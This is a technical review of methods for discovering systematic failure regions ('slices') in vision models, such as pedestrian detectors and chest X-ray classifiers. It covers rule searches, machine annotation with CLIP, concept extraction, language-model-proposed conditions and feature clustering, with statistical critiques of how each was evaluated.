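PRIM could be applied to a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. A tester could draw 2,000 street scenes with varied light, rain, distance and clothing, and mark those in which the detector misses a pedestrian within stopping distance. PRIM would then produce a trajectory of boxes, and a safety engineer would choose one by weighing its failure rate against its coverage and number of conditions. ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use no more than three or four regions, each with limits on two or three inputs. Unlike most policy analysts, the tester could then easily check the chosen box on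 hundreds of new scenes. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes methods that place additional runs near the edges of a box, where they help most in setting its limits.

Simulated scenes would also ease one of PRIM's difficulties, which is that it can remove a large category, such as dry weather, in a single step. In Kim and colleagues' scenes, fourteen kinds of weather are equally common by default, so each accounts for about 7% of the images, close to the size of the strip PRIM ordinarily removes.

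The same even sampling makes a box's support misleading. Blizzards are as common as clear weather in those scenes, so a box that contains 10% of the scenes may cover far more or far less than 10% of real driving. A tester has to estimate separately how often the box's conditions occur in the operational design domain.

### From the renderer to the road

The main objection to this work is that its rules may apply only to simulated images. Kim and colleagues trained and tested their detector on the same game, and the "Pranger" in their first rule is a vehicle that exists only in that game. Its shape or paint may cause errors on real streets too, but they did no tests on real images.

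Fahmy and colleagues give some evidence on both sides. The table compares their models' accuracy on simulated and real test images before retraining with SEDE.

| Model | Simulator | Simulated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head position | Simpler | 87.1% | 51.7% |
| Head position | More detailed | 85.2% | 51.0% |
| Points on the face | Simpler | 43.2% | 80.1% |

The gap is at least 34 points in every comparison, and its direction varies. The two sets of images also differ in the people and poses shown, so the renderer may not be the only cause. But a failure rate from either simulator would have been useless as an estimate of the real one.

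The simulators also could not reproduce some of the real failures. For four of the 31 clusters, the search found no simulated images in the cluster, and for a fifth it found none on which the model failed. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that the fifth case may be due to jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw. A search limited to simulator settings would miss such a weakness.

Retraining on images made from SEDE's rules improved all three models on real photographs, while retraining on random images from the simpler simulator made both of its models worse. This is the best evidence that something carries over from simulation, and it suggests that the rules probably capture something about the real failures. The evidence is indirect, because extra training on unusual head positions could help even if the exact limits in the rules were wrong. Fahmy and colleagues checked each rule on 500 images,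 all of them simulated.

A direct test would compare real failure rates inside and outside the region the rule describes. It needs few images, because the search was already done in simulation and only one planned comparison remains. By the earlier calculation, 25 independent real examples from the region give an 80% chance of confirming a failure rate of 30% against an average of 10%. For some rules, a tester can stage the conditions on a test track, as IIHS did with clothing and street lighting. Using existing photographs is harder, because they rarely come with a record of the lamp's position or the head's angle.

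## Rules over photographs described by machines

A tester can search a photograph collection for rules by having a machine supply the missing descriptors. Gannamaneni and colleagues did this for pedestrians in three collections. They took their descriptors from an ontology, a structured list of terms, that researchers had proposed for describing road users in operational design domains. CLIP then assigned each pedestrian one of two values for each property, such as young or adult. Each pedestrian was cropped from the photograph so that CLIP would not describe somebody else in the street. Gannamaneni and colleagues then recorded which pedestrians the model under test had missed and ran SliceLine on all single conditions and pairs.

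They checked CLIP's annotations by hand on 60 crops for each value. The table gives the share that were right.

| CLIP's annotation | BDD100k | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 84% | 97% | 85% |
| Young | 69% | 56% | 42% |
| Dark skin | 82% | 55% | 56% |
| Light skin | 99% | 95% | 89% |
| Not blurry | 48% | 95% | 84% |

BDD100k and Cityscapes contain street scenes, and RailSem19 contains scenes along railways and tramlines. A model asked the same question can produce good annotations for one collection and nearly useless ones for another, so a tester has to check the annotations again for each new collection.

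### Correcting for wrong annotations

Wrong annotations mix pedestrians from inside and outside a region, which usually makes a weakness look milder. Let $x$ be the true error rate inside the region and $y$ the rate outside it. A share $p$ of CLIP's "yes" annotations and a share $q$ of its "no" annotations are right. If the tested model's errors do not depend on whether CLIP was right, the error rates that the tester observes in the two groups are

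$$a = p\,x + (1-p)\,y \qquad\text{and}\qquad b = (1-q)\,x + q\,y$$

To remove $y$, multiply the first equation by $q$ and the second by $1-p$, and subtract. What remains is $qa-(1-p)b = (p+q-1)\,x$, so

$$x = \frac{q\,a-(1-p)\,b}{p+q-1}$$

Suppose the true error rate is 40% in the region and 10% outside, and 60% of the "yes" and 95% of the "no" annotations are right. The observed error rate is then 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28% for images annotated "yes" and 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5% for those annotated "no". The formula gives (0.95 × 0.28 − 0.4 × 0.115)/0.55 = 0.22/0.55 = 40%, the true rate in the region.

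Gannamaneni and colleagues could test the correction on their celebrity photographs because human annotations supply the true descriptors. The seven worst regions in their merged list, which combines searches with and without the correction, all involve hats. The error rates in these regions were 32% to 38% when estimated from CLIP's annotations alone and 51% to 69% after correction, while the true rates were 44% to 69%. On average, the correction reduced the error of the estimates from about 16 percentage points to 10, but it made six of the seven too high. The exception was women in hats, for whom the uncorrected rate was 38%, the corrected rate 61% and the true rate 69%. For people in hats without a beard, the correction raised the estimate from 33% to 69%, but the true rate was 51%.

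They also tried the method on an artificial table with 200,000 rows and nine yes/no descriptors. When the annotations were poor, a search without the correction found only a few of the roughly 30 weak regions. The merged list included most of them, along with some false ones. But the artificial annotation mistakes were unrelated to the model's errors, so this experiment could not test the formula's main assumption.

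### When the correction fails

If $p+q=1$, a "yes" and a "no" are equally likely to come from inside the region, and the annotation contains no information. Close to that point, the formula still gives an answer but greatly magnifies noise. Subtracting the corrected rate outside the region from the one inside shows by how much:

$$x-y = \frac{a-b}{p+q-1}$$

For "not blurry" in BDD100k, the denominator is 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, so the formula multiplies any observed difference by 5.3. With 60 checks per value, the denominator has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the right multiplier could easily be 4 or 10.

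More checks would solve that problem, but they would not help when the annotator and the tested model err on the same images. This is likely, because small, dark or half-hidden figures are hard for both. Suppose CLIP answers "yes" for 200 of 1,000 pedestrians, with the same accuracy as in the example above. The region then contains 120 pedestrians whom CLIP recognised as belonging to it and 40 whom it did not. If the detector misses 30% of the 120 and 70% of the 40, it still misses 40% of the whole region, but the observed rates become 22% and 13%, and the formula gives 29%. If the detector misses all of the 40 and 20% of the 120, the formula gives 17%, which conceals most of the weakness.

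The same dependence can make a weakness appear where there is none. Suppose the detector misses 10% of pedestrians both inside and outside the region, but 30% of the 80 people whom CLIP wrongly put in it. The formula then gives 25% for a region with no weakness. This could happen with skin colour in Cityscapes, where CLIP was wrong about 45% of the people it annotated as having dark skin. If many of them were light-skinned people standing in shadow, and the model often misses people in shadow, the search would report a problem with skin colour.

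Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the two kinds of error are sometimes related. Their full formula has extra terms for this relationship, but they left those terms out of the search because estimating them takes so much human work.

### Weak conditions for pedestrians

For each collection, the next table shows the worst region found and the largest of the five worst. The models are Faster R-CNN for BDD100k, SETR for Cityscapes, and a version of Panoptic-FCN that an industrial partner trained for RailSem19. SETR and Panoptic-FCN outline pedestrians pixel by pixel instead of drawing rectangles.

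| Collection | Overall error rate | Worst region | Estimated rate | Largest region | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k | 5.7% | Partly hidden, not blurry | 22.1% | Not blurry | 12.6% |
| Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10.5% | Dark skin | 5.9% |
| RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 100% | Young | 86.6% |

All five regions for BDD100k include "not blurry", all five for Cityscapes include "dark skin", and four of the five for RailSem19 include "young". However, several of the figures cannot be right. The 100% rate for RailSem19 is listed as 46 points above the average, which implies that a rate of 110% was capped. In the other two datasets, a subgroup has more misses than the group containing it. In Cityscapes, a 10.5% miss rate among 690 adults with dark skin gives 72 misses, but a 5.9% rate among all 997 pedestrians with dark skin gives only 59. In BDD100k, there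 are 107 misses among sharp pedestrians in dark clothing but only 98 among all sharp pedestrians.

The correction for pairs of conditions probably causes these contradictions. It assumes that CLIP's mistakes about one property are unrelated to its mistakes about the other, and it multiplies the two denominators. For "young" and "dark skin" in RailSem19, the denominators are 0.39 and 0.45, and their product is 0.18.

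The BDD100k result is also odd in itself, since one would expect blurry pedestrians to be harder to detect. At the listed sizes, the detector would miss about 13% of the sharp pedestrians and only 2% of the blurry ones. CLIP was right about fewer than half of the crops it annotated as sharp, so an annotation problem is the likelier explanation. The skin colour result has a somewhat better basis because its denominator is 0.50, and the possible harm is serious enough to check by hand.

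The listed sizes and rates imply about 110 misses in Cityscapes and 130 in BDD100k, so for such a check one person could annotate every missed pedestrian, along with a random sample of all pedestrians, in a day or two. A region's error rate is the overall rate times the region's share of the misses, divided by its share of all pedestrians (the identity from the start of the report), so no correction is needed.

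If 40 of the 110 missed pedestrians had dark skin, compared with 10% of the random sample, the miss rate for people with dark skin would be 1.5% × 0.36/0.10, or about 5.5%. Machine annotation would still have helped choose which property to check.

### Rules about the objects in a scene

A table with one row per image cannot always show which properties belong to the same object. "Contains a bicycle" and "contains something facing north" may both be true of an image in which only a bus faces north. *Inductive logic programming* avoids this problem by learning from facts about individual objects. The program receives a list of facts about each image and whether the model failed on it, then looks for rules that cover as many failures and as few successes as possible.

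Collevati, Eiter and Higuera, in *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, applied this to models with a planted weakness. They rendered 10,000 training images of toy-like vehicles, with three to six vehicles in each, and made five types appear only about twenty times each. Rarity alone did not lower recall, the share of true objects the detector classifies correctly, which was 100% for every class when the detector only had to separate, say, aircraft from land vehicles. Recall fell when a rare type had a common lookalike in another class. For example, recall for urban bicycles was 80% when utility bikes were in the class "urban bicycle" and the similar mountain bikes were in "sports bicycle".

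A typical rule is that a scene is hard if it contains a utility bike that faces north. The same logical language could express relations between objects, such as "a bicycle next to a car", but Collevati and colleagues have so far learned only rules about the properties of single objects and list relations as future work.

They ran three rule-learning programs under 21 settings, pooled the resulting rules and accepted a condition if at least a third of the rules contained it. For urban bicycles, 99% of the rules named the utility bike, 36% also named north and 34% south. Agreement among the rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the runs used the same images or subsets of them. FOLD-R++ found the planted type in all nine weak classes, Popper missed it in three, and FastLAS reached its one-hour limit on the full data for some classes.

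Retraining on 500 new images of each rare type, rendered to match the rules, raised recall for urban bicycles from 80% to 94%, and a second round raised it to 98%. The new images clearly helped, but they were not compared with 500 images of utility bikes facing in random directions, so the result is stronger evidence for the type named in the rule than for the direction. The same 2,500 test images were used to find the failures behind the rules, choose the training length and measure the improvement, which probably inflates the gains somewhat.

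Collevati and colleagues used real photographs of 11 kinds of vehicle from ImageNet and made four of the kinds rare. The language model GPT-4.1 described each photograph, covering the vehicle's type, colour, orientation and visibility, the background and the time of day, and people corrected the descriptions. After retraining with more photographs of the rare kinds, overall accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.6%. Accuracy rose from 62% to 90% on the class that contained tandem bicycles, but fell from 88% to 86% on vans.

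The rules selected here had one condition each: tandem bicycle, moped, jeep and station wagon. Counting errors by vehicle type would have given the same answer in a minute. The experiment shows that the whole procedure works on photographs with corrected descriptions, but it does not yet show that searching for logical rules reveals anything that isn't visible in a plain table of error counts.

### Concepts cut out of the images

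The tools described so far require somebody to name the properties in advance. *Demonstration of VCR* (Xu, Dhanani and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool, Visual Concept Reviewer (VCR), that takes them from the photographs instead. VCR builds its table in four steps.

1. A segmentation model, Meta's Segment Anything, divides each photograph into pieces such as a wheel, a pole or a patch of sky.
2. A relative of CLIP turns each piece into a list of numbers.
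3. A clustering program sorts the pieces into groups with similar numbers, 500 by default. Each group is a *concept*, and the tool labels it with the closest word from a list.
4. Each row of the table pairs a detector's rectangle with the true one. The columns count the pieces of each concept that overlap the rectangles or lie just beside them, and further columns record size, shape and crowding.

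The table records what lies near each object, so it captures a simple kind of relation. For cars, the worst region was "pole present, road absent", and the photographs showed poles in front of the cars.

The absence of a concept can also matter, for instance when a detector relies on wheels to recognise cars. But nearly every concept is absent from nearly every row, so a search that treats absences like other conditions produces far too many rules such as "sky, no toaster, no potato". VCR allows one absence per rule, and only if it noticeably changes which rows the rule selects. In the journal version, *VCR*, by Xu, Dhanani and colleagues (2026), the search took under ten seconds on 100,000 rows with 200 concepts, while SliceLine ran out of memory at 100 concepts. Part of VCR's speed comes from excluding rules with several absences, which SliceLine considered.

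In the journal version, Xu and colleagues tested the tool on 1,713 planted failures in three photograph collections. To plant each failure, they chose a group of objects and shifted the detector's rectangles for those objects until they overlapped the true rectangles too little. They then took ten examples from each reported region, counted how many belonged to the planted group, and kept the highest count among the top ten regions. They compared the tool with DOMINO, the clustering method described at the start of the report.

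VCR outscored DOMINO by 0.26 to 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the planted group was defined by an object's size or shape. This is unsurprising because VCR's table has columns for size and shape and DOMINO had none. For groups defined by content, such as "person next to water", the lead was 0.17 and 0.10 in two collections and only 0.008 in the third, COCO. Even these figures are somewhat biased towards VCR, because its ten examples were those with the largest errors in the region, which are the most likely to be planted, whereas DOMINO's were the most typical members of the cluster.

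Six machine learning practitioners also tried the tool on a real detector. For boats, the worst region was "clouds", where the average overlap between predicted and true rectangles was 0.52 below the overall average. When the practitioners looked at the photographs, they saw that the boats lay close together and that some of the "true" rectangles contained several boats at once. Part of the apparent weakness was therefore bad annotation, and clouds were not the cause. Someone who had only the rule might have collected more pictures of cloudy harbours.

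### Conditions proposed by a language model

*GH-ESD*, first released in December 2025 by researchers at Apple, replaces the list of properties with whole sentences. A language model reads a short description of the task and proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". It proposes more after reading captions of a sample of the images. A second model, which handles images and text, then checks whether each condition holds for each object. The method uses the probability of "yes", $c$, rather than a plain yes or no. It computes $c$ from the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", much as CLIP turns similarities into probabilities.

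If the condition describes a weakness, errors should become more common as $c$ rises. The program takes the objects with $c$ above 0.5, sorts them by $c$, and fits a straight line to the errors in each of several overlapping windows. It keeps the condition if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

A slope can easily exceed that threshold by chance. In a single window of 100 objects with scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and a constant error rate of 20%, the fitted slope has a standard deviation of 0.28. It therefore exceeds 0.2 about a quarter of the time even though there is no trend, and taking the steepest of several windows makes this more frequent. The version described earlier, which uses a rank correlation and a significance test, is a better choice, particularly with a correction for the number of conditions.

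The score $c$ measures the second model's confidence, which may differ from how strongly the condition holds. A car in the far distance is a clear case of "very distant car", but it covers so few pixels that the model may be unsure. The most distant cars could then get middling scores, and errors would not rise steadily with $c$. This may be why the program rejected "very distant cars" for lack of a consistent trend.

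To test the method, the researchers collected the errors of four detectors on about 12,000 images. Three of the researchers defined 21 kinds of detection failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning errors to these and to 21 further kinds for a segmentation model. On average, 73% of the method's ten best matches for a kind of detection failure were of that kind, compared with 63% for HiBug2, which combines short tags. The lead was larger for false alarms (64% against 51%) than for missed objects (79% against 72%). Short tags are poorly suited to describing a false alarm such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck", because the error comes from a resemblance between two things.

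However, the benchmark leaves out the hardest part of the task, which is ignoring scattered errors that could form a false pattern. The data contain no such errors because the researchers replaced every prediction outside the defined failures with the correct answer. The result shows that the method can match objects to a described failure, but gives little indication of how often it would report a weakness that is not there.

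*GH-ESD* also reports that ordinary retraining on images with bicycles raised average precision for bicycles, a summary of detection quality, from 27.2 to 28.6. Retraining that gave extra weight to cases like "bicycle partially occluded by a person" reached 33.6. But the second run also used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain some of the gain.

### A fixed list or an open one

A fixed list keeps the search small, so each finding requires less evidence. The next table applies the Bonferroni correction to lists of the sizes used in these studies. As before, the average error rate is 10% and a region holds 50 images. The last column gives the chance of confirming a region with a true error rate of 30%.

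| List | Candidate regions | Errors needed | Chance of confirming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six yes/no properties, up to two at once | 72 | 14 | 67% |
| GH-ESD's sentences | 102 | 14 | 67% |
| HiBug2's tag combinations | 3,666 | 17 | 32% |
| 500 concepts, up to three present at once | 20.8 million | 22 | 3% |

The last row is too pessimistic, since most combinations of three concepts occur in too few images to count as candidates, but the differences are still large. They also show that a search over open-ended proposals can stay small if a language model writes complete conditions, rather than hundreds of small properties that must then be combined. The 102 sentences matched 90% of the failures defined by the researchers, compared with 71% for the 3,666 tag combinations. The same language model wrote the sentences and judged the matches, so the comparison may be biased in the sentences' favor.

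A fixed list can leave out conditions that matter. The pedestrian list that Gannamaneni and colleagues used has no entry for posture, reflective clothing or street lighting, all of which mattered in the studies at the start of the report. Their search could not have found a failure with reflective strips, however many images it had. They accept that an incomplete list limits any method of this kind. Open proposals only reduce the problem, and *GH-ESD* gives no guarantee that its conditions are complete.

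More conditions also mean more annotations of unknown quality. Checking 60 crops for each of the ten values in BDD100k took 600 human judgements. Checking 60 "yes" and 60 "no" answers for each of 102 sentences would take 12,240. Without such checks, a tester cannot tell whether a condition describes no weakness or the annotating model fails to recognise it.

For safety work, a fixed list also has an advantage over one that a language model writes afresh each time, because a tester can run the same list on the next version of the vision model and compare the results.

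The two approaches work better together, though. In the tests of *GH-ESD*, conditions the language model wrote from the task description alone scored 0.62, those based on captions scored 0.21, and both together scored 0.73. Most of the benefit therefore came from general knowledge that the model could supply before seeing any image. A tester could ask for such proposals once, have safety experts add to them and remove irrelevant ones, and finalize the list before looking at any errors. The search then stays small enough to confirm a moderate weakness, and people need to check annotations only for the remaining conditions.

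## Grouping images by learned features, and what people conclude from the groups

Nearly every search described so far starts from conditions stated in words. The alternative approach uses learned features to group images with similar errors, and a person then tries to describe each group in words. The tester needs the correct answers for the images but no descriptors.

### How Domino forms a group

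Domino, the method that grouped the celebrity photographs at the start of the report, comes from *Domino* (2022) by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues. It has three steps.

1. CLIP, or a similar model trained on medical data, turns each image into a list of numbers.
2. A *mixture model* sorts the images into groups.
3. For each group, the program averages the lists, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and looks through thousands of phrases for the one that best matches what is left.

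A mixture model assumes that each image comes from one of several hidden groups. In Domino, every group has a typical list of numbers with some spread around it, and its own frequencies of correct answers and of model answers. An image with features $z$, correct answer $y$ and model answer $\hat y$ fits group $j$ to the degree

$$P(j)\times \mathcal N(z\mid \mu_j,\Sigma_j)\times P(y\mid j)^{\gamma}\times P(\hat y\mid j)^{\gamma}$$

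Here $P(j)$ is the group's share of the images, and the second factor is a bell curve around the group's centre $\mu_j$. The program starts from a rough guess, computes how well each image fits each group, recalculates the groups from their likely members, and repeats these last two steps until the fit stops improving.

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much weight the answers get relative to the features. Suppose every image shows a stop sign, and the features fit groups A and B equally well. The model misses 10% of the signs in group A and 80% in group B. With the default $\gamma$ of 10, a missed sign favors B by a factor of 8¹⁰, about a billion, and a detected sign favors A by a factor of about three million. Two nearly identical photographs therefore end up in different groups if the model detects the sign in one and misses it in the other. Only a clear difference in features can outweigh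 the effect of a right or wrong answer.

Domino needs only the model's answers, so it works on models available only through an online service. Its groups can also follow a diagonal boundary, such as the one between objects close enough to see in the available light and objects too far away. PRIM needs several boxes to describe the objects that are too far away. Domino could capture them in one group if its features captured distance, but CLIP's features capture distance poorly.

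The drawback is that a group has no stated condition, and the formula uses the correct label, so it cannot place a new, unlabelled photograph. A tester can leave out the labels and assign new photographs by their features alone, but the group then includes similar photographs that the model handles correctly, which lowers the group's error rate.

### Early tests with planted failures

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity to measure how often such methods work. They created failures in three ways. Some cases had a rare subclass that made up 1% to 10% of its class. In others, the correct answer was correlated with something else, as a collapsed lung is with a chest drain, so a model could learn to look for the drain. In the rest, up to 30% of the labels in one subclass were wrong.

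Domino found the planted failure in 36% of cases, about 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. On photographs, it ranked the failure's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of failure. The name was in the top ten in about half the cases.

A much simpler method, grouping images by the correct answer and the vision model's answer, beat the mixture model on correlated failures in photographs. If a vision model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will have no drain, so the group of missed cases is already close to the group of collapsed lungs without drains.

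*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* introduced SpotCheck, which tests these methods on models that detect squares in drawings of coloured shapes. The researchers trained 100 models, each with one to three planted failures. To plant a failure, they mislabelled every training picture that met certain conditions, such as containing both a square and a circle. The models were right on almost none of the pictures that met these conditions and on about 99% of the others, so the researchers knew every weakness.

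They also introduced a new method, PlaneSpot. It compresses the tested model's features to two numbers per image, adds the model's confidence as a third, and fits a mixture model to these numbers to group the images. It then ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors, so a group with 20 errors in 25 images scores 16 and one with 40 errors in 160 images scores 10.

The table compares PlaneSpot with Domino, Spotlight and Barlow. Spotlight looks for dense regions with high loss, and Barlow fits a decision tree to learned features. On the drawings, a group counted as real if at least 80% of its images came from one planted failure, and a failure counted as found if such groups covered at least 80% of its images. The last column uses photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, for which the researchers lowered both thresholds to 50%.

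| Method | Failures found, drawings | False groups, drawings | Failures found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The low rates of false groups are weak evidence about ordinary models, because the tested models made almost no errors outside the planted regions, which left hardly any errors from which to build a false group. The researchers also left out models for which a method found nothing, because they could not tell how many of its groups to count. They could not calculate the rate for photographs.

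When a model had more failures, every method found a smaller share of them and reported more false groups, in large part because the methods merged two failures into one group. All the methods except Spotlight did worse on failures defined by more conditions, which affect fewer images. Failures that depended on the square's position in the picture were harder for every method to find. Two settings of Spotlight performed almost equally on average but differed clearly on failures of a given size, so one setting may not suit all the failures in a model.

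The effects of the number and size of failures also appeared in photographs, but were harder to separate. Training on wrong labels produced every intended failure in only 65 of 90 models, and it worked less well for narrow failures such as "elephants with people" when a model was supposed to learn several. The researchers therefore trained more sets of models in which only one of the two factors varied.

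### Newer methods

Domino and PlaneSpot were designed in the hope that groups of images with similar features would also make sense to a person. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, made this coherence an explicit goal of the search. They link each image to its $k$ nearest neighbours by learned features. The *manifold compactness* of a group is the average number of a member's nearest neighbours that are also in the group. In samples of 150 faces from a celebrity collection, it was 0.07 for people in general, 0.35 for blond people and 0.38 for blond women.

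Their method, MCSD, gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+\lambda\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j\,q_{ij}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on image $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is one of the nearest neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The total weight cannot exceed a share of the images that the tester chooses. Suppose λ is 0.5. An isolated error with a loss of 3 adds 3 to the total. An image that the model got right, with a loss of 0.1 and eight links to and eight from the group, adds 8.1, so the search takes it first. A large λ therefore makes the method less likely to pick out errors and leave their correctly classified lookalikes behind.

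Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on 886 of the cases that Eyuboglu and colleagues built. The table gives the share of a group's ten most typical images that came from the planted failure.

| Method | Correlated | Rare | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

PlaneSpot came first in the SpotCheck comparison and last in this one. One likely reason is that it uses the tested model's own features. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found that such features scored nearly 15 points lower than CLIP's on photographs, although the gap was much smaller for correlated failures. Domino, PlaneSpot and MCSD each did best in a comparison run by their own developers, so a tester with a new model has little basis for choosing among them.

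MCSD also works for detectors because it needs only a loss for each example. On street scenes, it found a group of pedestrians for which the detector's average precision was 54%, compared with 71% overall, and the sample pictures all showed night scenes. Pictures chosen by loss alone had no visible pattern. The detector's average precision on all pedestrians at night may be closer to the overall 71%, because the search still selects for high losses.

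*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) returns to named properties. It requires a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts properties such as a bird's size and wing colour and then chooses the species group from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE takes the images the model got wrong and changes one predicted property at a time to see which properties affect the answer most. It groups the errors by their scores on these properties and lists the properties that best define each group.

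CB-SLICE was tested on four image collections with known weaknesses, such as land birds photographed over water. With one way of training the models, 83% to 100% of the ten most typical images in the best-matching group belonged to the known weakness, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models. This comparison favours CB-SLICE because it discards all correctly classified images before grouping the rest. If a weakness accounts for a fifth of a model's errors, the best of twenty random groups of ten errors will usually contain four or five images from that weakness, so random grouping would usually score 40% or 50%.

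CB-SLICE can suggest why a model failed. One group contained land birds that the model took for water birds because it had wrongly judged them to be medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized in the collection were water birds. Because the group contained only errors, it couldn't show how often the model failed on similar images. The model classified about 80% of all land birds over water correctly. The method also needs property labels for training (112 for the birds). When a group matched no known weakness, Konforti and colleagues could judge it only by looking at examples.

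*SEG4SEG* (Weng, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to medical segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or lesion pixel by pixel. The paper sorted the possible causes of systematic errors into categories, then tested adapted grouping methods on four types of planted failure and two real ones, with explicit criteria for success. The methods could identify systematic errors without manual annotations. Because most of these tests used planted failures, they don't show how many false groups the methods would report for a hospital's own model.

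### Groups in a model with no planted failures

Several of the same researchers also studied an ordinary model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used a simplified version of Domino to divide 22,281 test images into 15 groups. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, but only from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded properties such as age, sex and camera position. The researchers conclude that grouping images by learned features reveals larger gaps than grouping them by recorded properties.

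In the worst group, the model labeled 98% of the enlarged hearts as enlarged and only 2% of the normal ones as normal, so it answered "enlarged" for almost every image. Its 61% accuracy is just the share of enlarged hearts in the group. The figures for the whole test set imply that the model's positive answers are right about 58% of the time, so any large collection of them would have similarly low accuracy. Because the method uses the model's answers to form groups, it can produce such a group even when the images share no weakness.

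The two groups with the next lowest accuracy, 76% and 77%, also had unusually many positive answers. An earlier version of the work, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), reports a group of 738 skin images with 5% accuracy. Only 17 of these images were positive, so a model that answered "positive" for nearly all of them would have the same accuracy.

Other groups matched something visible, such as side views or tubes and wires on the patient. But for seven of the 15 groups, at least part of the description was "unknown". Two groups with similar recorded properties differed in accuracy by six points. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that medical experts should examine such pairs for a property missing from the records.

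### Fifteen people and sixty groups

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured whether people who look at a group draw the right conclusion, which none of the tests above did. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, they trained a model to recognise objects in COCO photographs, without planting any failures, and chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of images in which the model had missed the object. This made 60 groups, each shown as 20 pictures.

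The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each group. For each group, they wrote one description of the kind of image on which the model did poorly, marked the images that matched it, and rated how hard the group was to describe. This produced 180 hypotheses.

To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank all the images of the object by similarity to the description. They went through the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 most typical images of the object. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 hypotheses and left out the other 44.

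Seventy of the 136 (51%) were correct. The share was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Chance explains few of the successes. With 15 matching images and a true accuracy of 80% on both sets, a gap of more than 20 points appears about 4% of the time.

The percentages depend heavily on how the matching images are found. CLIP tends to pick clear, typical pictures. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the hundred most typical pictures but only 58% of all broccoli pictures. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the check in two other ways. One compared the matching images with all images of the object, and the other also changed the ranking to favour images that fitted the full description better than they fitted the object's name alone.

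| Check | All | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with typical images | 51% | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Compared with all images | 37% | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Compared with all images, changed ranking | 68% | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The methods rank in the same order each time, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage. Even by the strictest check, one in five guesses based on randomly chosen errors was right, so a tester without special software can learn something from an hour looking at the model's mistakes.

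Participants found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors. Their descriptions matched about 13 of the 20 pictures, compared with 9 for random errors. But the number of matching pictures barely predicted whether a hypothesis was correct, with a correlation of 0.06 across the two methods. Descriptions that matched at least 15 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these groups.

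People also disagreed about what they saw. All three viewers gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different ones for 30%. For one group, all three wrote that the model did poorly on broccoli on pizza. These figures may overstate agreement, because two descriptions counted as the same if either of two judges thought so. The judges disagreed on 22 of the 48 pairs counted as the same.

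The participants were students looking at everyday objects. A radiologist might describe a group of X-rays more reliably, but expertise would not change how the methods choose the pictures, which is the main problem.

### Why an easily described group can mislead

Johnson and colleagues suggest that these methods pick the errors out of a larger set of images on which the model does well. In an example from the SpotCheck researchers, a model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people, and a method that looks for errors can collect the other 10%. A person who sees only these will correctly describe them as "zebras with people", but will wrongly conclude that the model always fails on such photographs.

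A rule search also exaggerates error rates, because the highest measured rate among many regions is usually partly due to chance. The effect is much smaller than with grouping, since a rule includes every image that meets its condition. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of zebras with people, and the true error rate is 10%. Even if this rule had the highest measured rate of 10,000 equally large candidates, the earlier formula puts that rate at only about 14%. A grouping method can return just the 100 errors, for a measured rate of 100%.

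More labels reduce how much a rule search exaggerates the error rate, but they may not help a grouping method. With 10,000 photographs of zebras with people, the rule's measured rate would fall to about 11%, while the grouping method could return a group of 1,000 images that are all errors, for a measured rate of 100%. A very long rule can have nearly the same problem, as did the 28-condition rule that selected six patients, but limiting rules to two or three conditions prevents it.

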